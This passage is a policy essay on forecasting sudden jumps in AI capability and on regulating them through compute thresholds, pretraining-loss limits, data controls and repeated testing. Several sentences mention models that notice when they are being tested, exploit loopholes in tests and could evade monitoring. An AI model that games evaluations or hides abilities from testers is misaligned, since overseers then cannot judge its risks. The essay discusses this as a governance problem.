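The MATH result came from Minerva, which Google announced on the day the forecast closed. The previous record was about 7%. If the contest had ended a day earlier, the forecasters would have been a little too optimistic, and nobody would have remembered their forecast as a failure. Forecasts of a score on a given date do badly with jumps because a forecaster who is wrong only about the week can still miss the score by a wide margin.

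Steinhardt then made a personal forecast for the following year, and wrote down in advance which improvements might raise the scores and by how much. The forecast was good. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast (41% of the probability lay below it) and the MMLU result at the 66th. Most of the listed improvements happened. The important omission was data, because Steinhardt had allowed for larger models but forgot that they would also train on more text.

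Other forecasters were far too cautious. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Specialists gave it 8.6%. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

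A survey of 421 people on what AI would do in 2025 went better. Most of them worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts:

| Benchmark | End of 2024 | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
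| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's forecasters made their predictions after o1 and o3 had shown what reasoning models could do, and 2025 mostly continued that trend. The survey is therefore good evidence that forecasters can follow a steep trend once it has begun, but much weaker evidence that they can see one coming. Even people who expect fast progress can underestimate it. One such forecaster made predictions in mid-January and by early March thought one of them, on the length of software task that models complete half the time, was clearly too cautious (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

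The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that before 2030 progress could plausibly slow, continue steadily, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. It does not try to predict when sudden gains will occur.

### FrontierMath, from 2% to nearly 90%

FrontierMath, released in November 2024, was designed to last. Mathematicians wrote hundreds of new problems that would each take a specialist hours or days, with answers that a program can check. The best models solved about 2%. A month later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, was shocked and expected o3 to win an Olympiad gold easily. The essay argues that people read too much into this score, partly because the small o3-mini model came close to it. Glazer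 was wrong about o3, but other systems reached gold level seven months after the announcement.

Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a set of especially hard problems, to its FrontierMath benchmark. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

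| Model | Version of the test | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | First | – | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | First | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Second | – | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Second | 87% | 88% |

The score rose from 38% to 75%, but the test changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the June 2026 version addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If the old answer key was wrong on all 19, a perfect model would have scored 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was well over half of that maximum. Forecasts that extended the trend in the old scores were therefore based partly on mistakes in the answer key.

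*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reported on September 12, 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, less than two years after the first version of FrontierMath appeared. Its staff had already concluded that the old kind of reasoning test was finished, and Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises their May 2026 advice that a new benchmark has to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and experts who can still outperform the model. If designers give up easy grading, future scores will be slower to produce and easier to dispute, and forecasters will have less evidence to use.

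### What a finished model can still gain

A hidden capability is an ability that a finished model has but does not show until somebody adds a tool, better instructions, more computing power or a little extra training. Hidden capabilities can cause a jump without a new pretraining run. In autumn 2025, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model had solved. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* suggests the likely reason is that it was the only model in the comparison that could search the web.

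*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount as each such addition. If a model with a web browser does as well as a model without one trained with ten times the compute, the browser is worth a factor of ten. Most of the additions reviewed were worth more than a factor of five, and some more than twenty, while any extra training usually used less than 1% of the compute of the original run. These figures describe the models of 2023 and may not hold for current ones.

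In October 2026, First Proof (2026) had thirty experts grade AI solutions to ten research problems in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models, solved seven alone at a cost of $36. ProofCouncil, a harness (software that directs a model's work) built on Astra by an academic team, solved nine for $1,888. In the previous round, the bare model had solved five and the harness seven, so the harness had already reached the score that the bare model got one round later. The test is small and its problems changed between rounds, but the harness's lead is consistent with a claim reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that forecasting programs built around a model are about nine months ahead of the model alone.

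Epoch AI supplied an even clearer case with a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) allowed each model one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then let Astra try again, with more money and different set-ups, and it solved three more:

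| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the last three problems cost more than $300, so the spending limit alone was enough to prevent them. The extra attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, and most of the money went to problems that Astra never solved.

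Spending isn't always the obstacle. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve another of Epoch AI's open problems, a question about hypergraphs. AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem* reports that three more models solved the problem after Epoch AI introduced a general scaffold, meaning a harness not tailored to one problem.

When developers test a model before release, a failed attempt is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. If a model succeeds one time in three, a single attempt misses the ability two times in three, and ten attempts miss it about 2% of the time. Testers therefore need many attempts, good tools and a budget at least as large as a determined user's. Even then, they can test only with existing harnesses, and somebody may build a better one after release. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often notice when they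 are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

### Signals available to outsiders

Outsiders can look for signs of new training material in public job advertisements. The June 2026 issues of Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* include an analysis of 1,604 postings for AI jobs in China. A laboratory or contractor that starts hiring tax accountants to write and grade tasks is probably about to train on tax work. Outsiders can't tell from the advertisement how many tasks the accountants will write or whether training on them works.

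Reports of contracts with environment vendors give a rough idea of budgets, but vendors and their customers have little reason to disclose details. Anyone can share tasks on the Environments Hub, which the American start-up Prime Intellect opened in 2025, but public environments tend to arrive after commercial models already have the skills they train, as SWE-Gym did.

A new benchmark can be the best of these signals if it is clear who commissioned it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to most of the problems, which suggests it expected to need a hard maths test soon. But the funding became public only in December 2024, at about the time OpenAI announced o3's score. This access doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 it could not.

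None of these signals covers private environments, which are the majority, and none would have given warning of Claude Mythos Preview. They are better for identifying which kinds of work developers care about than for predicting when a jump will come.

### Environments that AI builds

AI is starting to do the work that these signals track. Of the 68 Erdős problems, 50 already existed in Lean from a Google project, and Epoch AI had an AI system translate the other 18. Once a problem is in Lean, a computer can reward a correct proof even if no human knows the answer. So a model that reliably translates problems into Lean can also produce training tasks without an expert writing an answer key. AI can produce coding tasks too, and agents have already built 100,000 from public projects.

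If this works well in other fields, the fourth condition on the list would nearly always hold, and a laboratory could start training on a skill within days of choosing it. Vendor contracts and job advertisements would then be less informative than they are now.

Checking remains the obstacle. If a problem is mistranslated into Lean, a model is rewarded for proving the wrong statement, and Epoch AI, whose staff are not Lean experts, was still looking for specialists to review the 18. Lean proofs can also be very long. An OpenAI model settled a famous Erdős question about distances between points in 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. Most office work has no equivalent of Lean. A model that writes both the task and the grader may make the same mistake in each, and nobody will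 notice until the trained model is in use.

Some researchers take seriously the possibility that tasks built by people or by AI teach too narrowly to cause a sudden general gain. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge describes a future in which AI is superb at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but a persistent gap between practice and reality holds it back at everything else. Millidge thinks this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already improves skills beyond the ones practised. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, is more sympathetic to the idea. Schulman says each new model impresses people for about a month, until they find the areas where its judgment is poor, and that these weaknesses limit how much the whole system can do.

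Current scores are only slightly uneven across skills. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's maths index, 164 on its software index and 166 overall. If the two scales are comparable, the six-point gap between maths and software is less than half a year of progress at recent rates. That doesn't settle the argument, because developers train heavily on both maths and code. A fairer test would measure a skill that nobody has built training tasks for, before and after other skills jump.

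## Governing jumps that do not depend on more hardware

Most laws on advanced AI use training compute to decide which models they cover. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times the number used to train GPT-3. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these two laws with a similar one in Illinois. All three rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports.

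Lawmakers had practical reasons to base thresholds on compute. A developer can work out a training run's compute in advance from the number of chips and days. Runs above the threshold need a big data centre, which is hard to hide, and their cost keeps universities and small firms below it. Data has no comparable measure. A billion tokens of forum posts and a billion tokens of worked maths solutions are the same amount of text, but there is no accepted formula for how differently they affect a model's capability.

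One early rule took the kind of training data into account. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models in general, but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What better data does to a compute threshold

Suppose lawmakers choose 10²⁶ operations because they worry about what a model trained with that much compute can do. Better data and algorithms then reduce the compute needed for the same ability. How fast the line goes out of date depends on which estimate of these gains is right:

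| Estimate of efficiency gains | Gain over two years | Compute for the same ability after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 2.8 times | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Threefold a year | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Sixfold a year | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

The first rate comes from Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which supports the law but expects its threshold to need repeated updates. If the threshold isn't updated, it will miss efficient new models and still cover older, weaker ones. The other two rates are the estimates by Ho's team and Epoch AI. At the fastest rate, the model also drops below the European threshold.

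A jump can do the same thing much faster. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training initially improved results on tests such as MATH about as much as using ten times more training compute would have. On those tests, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations and the new method would match an older kind of model trained with 10²⁶.

Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models appear to fall below California's compute threshold. Anthropic disclosed that they took less than 10²⁶ operations, and *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this figure includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run. California's count includes them too, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A reply to the LessWrong post points out that Anthropic said "most", so its largest models may have used more.

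Anthropic probably remains covered, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. The gap matters more for a company that reaches similar ability without training a model that large. Kilpatrick (2025), a law firm, cited an Epoch AI projection of about ten models at or above 10²⁶ operations by 2026. If outsiders have been overestimating training compute, as Kaplan says they typically have for Claude, the actual number could be smaller.

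The same problem affects proposals for international agreements that would monitor large computing clusters. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 of them for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁵ would need about 2,900. A monitoring system designed to find the larger cluster could easily miss the smaller one. backslashN worries that it may soon be possible to train capable models on computers that nobody is monitoring.

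California's law allows for some revision. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but the department cannot adopt them itself. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the hack involving OpenAI, an omission that its sponsor, Scott Wiener, calls a mistake.

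The European Commission has more freedom because it can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it based on other criteria, including the quality or size of the model's training data. This gives the Commission a legal way to respond to a jump caused by new data, provided it learns about the data.

Caputo (2025) objects in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on compute thresholds treat ever-larger pretraining runs as the route to capability, just as companies turn to other methods. Changing the threshold would not meet this objection, and lowering it would also bring in many harmless models and developers with few staff to handle the paperwork.

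### Should developers limit pretraining loss instead?

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on pretraining loss, alongside other measurements. Companies would promise not to train past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a stated milestone. An example of such a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not predict what they will be.

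GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876. At the 2022 to 2025 pace, reducing it to 0.70 would have taken eight years. Cotra and Denain estimate that loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, and at that rate the same reduction would take a little over one year. The faster rate is uncertain. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact and that OpenAI admits its test text is small.

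A company can get around a compute limit just by becoming more efficient, but not a loss limit, because better text, better algorithms and larger runs all lower the loss. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but raises three objections to using it as a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes the objections in detail.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. A limit based on loss could stop GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which was more capable but had a higher loss.

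The second is that a company could make its loss look worse while barely harming the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Loss depends on the logarithm of the probability given to each token, so a single Z in the test text makes it infinite. A less extreme version would be harder to spot. If the model gives a probability of one in a billion to a kind of token that makes up 1% of the text, that adds 0.01 × 20.7, or about 0.21, to the average loss. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would then have a measured loss of about 0.90, roughly the same as GPT-4o's, and be almost as useful as before.

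Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to bring out hidden capabilities. They are less sure auditors could catch changes that have an innocent explanation, such as a new way of splitting text into tokens.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports a point from Anthropic's reply, that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

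This third objection is the most serious for a policy aimed at jumps. A loss limit would not have stopped the reasoning models that arrived in 2024, because they came from reinforcement learning on top of models whose pretraining had hardly changed.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies, as Pachocki acknowledges, because their software splits text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model's loss is 0.90 per token. If the other's splits it into 130, its model's loss is 0.69 per token, which is inside Pachocki's danger window. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. This seems fixable, since a third party could score every company's model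 on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters.

Larsen and colleagues support the limit anyway, as a first standard that companies could amend. Their biggest worry is overhang, meaning progress that researchers have made but not yet used. If companies keep improving their algorithms while the limit holds, a company that breaks it could catch up very quickly, and a thief could use the same discoveries. They also think post-training alone might turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit.

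Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measurements could support a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a period before using a new frontier model to develop a stronger one.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting how a company uses its computing power. Each company would log its chip hours and label what they were used for. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without a limit and 20% with one. They concede that their basic method is too easy to cheat, but think extra audits could hold the error to about 6%.

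| Measure | Does it register better pretraining text? | Does it register new training environments? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Only the operations spent on them | Efficiency gains make any fixed line outdated |
| Pretraining loss | Yes | No | Companies can distort it, and tokens differ |
| Ability after all training | Yes | Yes | The result comes only once the model exists |
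| Share of compute for capabilities research | No | No, but it limits the experiments behind them | Somebody has to decide which work counts |

Only the third measure detects both ways that new data can raise ability. It is also the one that depends on benchmarks, which become less useful over time, and it can't stop a training run before the ability appears.

### Selling environments to Chinese laboratories

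Governments could also try to control the data itself. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) calls for the United States to stop its companies from selling custom training data and environments to Chinese AI developers. Dagher argues that the US already restricts chips, but almost no law covers the firms that make these products. By one industry count, four American companies have more than 75% of this market.

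Dagher proposes building on a Justice Department programme that bars the sale of Americans' bulk personal data to China. It exempts data that does not relate to individuals, so most training environments fall outside it. A new executive order would extend the programme to "AI development services", ban direct sales to listed Chinese developers, and make vendors check who owns their other customers and what those customers plan to train. Public datasets would stay legal, partly to avoid a conflict with free-speech protections.

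Dagher concedes that no rule will fully stop the flow of data to China, but argues that the structure of the trade helps enforcement. Vendors serve a handful of well-known customers and employ tens of thousands of contractors who could earn 10% to 30% of any penalty by reporting violations.

Dagher reports that the six leading Chinese laboratories spend over $500 million a year with American data companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) traces the figure to two entrepreneurs, who heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers data labelling in general, so the amount spent on environments is unknown. The newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to work for Chinese laboratories, but its evidence varied by vendor. It saw data indicating that one of them, Mercor, had sold coding environments to Alibaba.

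Mercor's own guide suggests how much such a purchase could improve a model. After training on 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 succeeded on 27.3% of 480 separate tasks, up from 16.1%. The guide doesn't say that Alibaba bought the tasks.

The ban can't stop Chinese companies from making a substitute. DeepSeek has extracted coding tasks from GitHub for its own model, and AI agents can build many more from public projects. Code is the easiest case because the tests already exist. Tasks based on office work are harder to build. Dagher describes an evaluation suite for which Mercor hired 256 bankers, consultants, lawyers and other professionals, who averaged nearly 13 years of experience and spent five to ten days each building simulated firms. The ban would probably slow Chinese progress most on such work. It would also give Chinese companies a reason to build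 the data industry they now lack.

China is considering controls of its own. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of key training data abroad and downloads of their models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says that these talks, which began in June 2026, had produced no decision or published rule. If both countries go ahead, researchers elsewhere who rely on downloadable Chinese models could be among those who lose out.

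### Hazardous biological data

The case for withholding data is stronger in biology than in software. A program can generate coding tasks and check the answers, but measuring how a mutation changes the spread of a virus requires an experiment, which may take years and a high-security laboratory. Models that are already capable in a subject can generate more material about it, but not new measurements.

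In February 2026, researchers proposed in the journal *Science* that governments sort biological data into five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most data would remain open. The strictest levels would cover new results that link a dangerous pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or escapes immunity. Scientists who needed this data could apply for access and work on secure computers.

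Much of the existing material is already public, which weakens such controls. A 2025 experiment used public sequences to undo part of the protection in Evo 2, a model of DNA. The Arc Institute had left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the model's training data, so it did poorly on them. Another group then trained a version of Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. It got better at predicting the sequences of viruses it had not seen, but it was only slightly better than chance at picking out coronavirus variants that escape immunity. It scored 0.6 on that task, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

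This favors a rule that covers new experimental results and exempts old sequences. Even a narrow rule would hinder vaccine designers, who want the same measurements. The value of open biological data is also unusually well documented. AlphaFold 2 learned from a public database that biologists had been filling for 49 years, and those who deposited protein structures in 1975 could not have foreseen this use.

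### Filtering the pretraining text

Developers can also remove dangerous material before they train a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on text without material related to biological weapons. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, and a small classifier then decided which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the compute. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects and far worse on questions about biological threats.

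The more important test was whether someone could teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The group trained them on up to 300 million tokens of biological-threat text, and filtering resisted this training more than ten times as well as methods that teach a finished model to refuse or forget. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download, because their users can remove ordinary safeguards.

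The filtered models could still use the missing information when the group put it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool could look it up and use it. It is also unclear whether the result holds for models hundreds of times larger, which may be able to work out the missing facts from general biology.

Filtering training text works for dangerous knowledge found in identifiable documents, but not every dangerous skill comes from such documents. Hacking relies on the same understanding of code that makes a model good at repairing software, so a developer who removed the text that teaches it would lose most of what customers pay for. Filtering therefore offers little protection against a jump that comes from reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks.

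### Publishing tests of dangerous skills

A benchmark that a program can score can also be used to train models. Publishing a test of virus engineering or hacking with its grader would let anyone train a model in the skill the test measures. ChinaTalk raised the same concern about commercial environments in biology and cybersecurity, though it found no proof that the reported sales included such environments.

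Researchers have handled the risk in different ways. In 2024, a group led by the Center for AI Safety removed the most sensitive questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and published the remaining 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The group behind the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test kept the questions private but let selected developers use them.

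Keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public, and it found serious flaws in most of the ones it checked. If a private test of bioweapons knowledge had a similar error rate, a company might restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one, and few outsiders could tell. Giving several independent groups access under contract would reduce this problem without making the questions public.

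Withholding a benchmark may also achieve less than it seems. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model on one maths problem, it improved about as much as it did with 1,209. If dangerous skills behave similarly, a model that already has most of the ability needs very few examples, and publishing a sample of the test provides much of the training benefit of publishing all of it. That experiment used easy problems and a model that had trouble with the answer format, so it can't settle whether dangerous skills behave this way.

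Most datasets have nothing to do with weapons, and limiting open data in general would do more harm than good. The limits would barely affect commercial laboratories, which build or buy their own environments, but would hurt people who have no alternative. CIFAR-10 let students try ideas on laptops, and much of what outsiders know about reinforcement learning comes from experiments on the public MATH problems. Safety research needs open data too. O'Brien and Casper's group could compare filtered and unfiltered models only because it controlled all their training text, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model.

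Restrictions on open data are also hard to enforce. Once people have copied a dataset, its owner can't recall it. Keeping a dataset private doesn't always stop others from recreating it either, since two outsiders rebuilt OpenAI's WebText collection within a year. A rule is most likely to work if it applies before publication and covers a small amount of material that is expensive to recreate.

### Disclosure and repeated testing

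Regulators could instead ask developers what data they used. The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the model's training content, using an official template. The template covers public datasets, licensed material, text copied from websites, user data and synthetic data. Lawmakers intended the summary mainly to help copyright holders find out whether a company had used their work.

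The summary would be a poor warning of a jump, because it comes out with the model and is too general to show, for example, that a company has just bought 50,000 accounting tasks. More usefully, the Act lets the Commission's AI Office ask for technical documentation that describes where the training data came from, how much there was and how the developer selected it. Companies will resist sharing much of this, since their choice of tasks reveals their plans to competitors, but the office doesn't have to publish the answers. With access to the dates, it could check which new inputs arrived shortly before a jump, which outsiders can't do for Claude Mythos Preview.

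Retesting models after each substantial change would help even when nobody knows what caused an improvement. California's law already requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Deciding what counts as substantial is difficult. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as the model's new developer only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Almost none of the important changes would meet that threshold. InstructGPT's entire post-training used less than 2% of GPT-3's compute, and most of the later improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed used under 1%.

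A rule based on results would work better. Developers could run a cheap, broad set of tests at regular intervals during post-training, and run the expensive tests for dangerous skills whenever the broad score has risen by a set amount. They would need to do this before staff start using the model, because it can cause harm inside the company too. Even repeated tests can miss hidden capabilities, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

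Thorough testing is expensive as well. Epoch AI's extra attempts at the Erdős problems cost more than $220,000. A laboratory that trains frontier models can afford that every few weeks, but a university group that fine-tunes a downloaded model can't.
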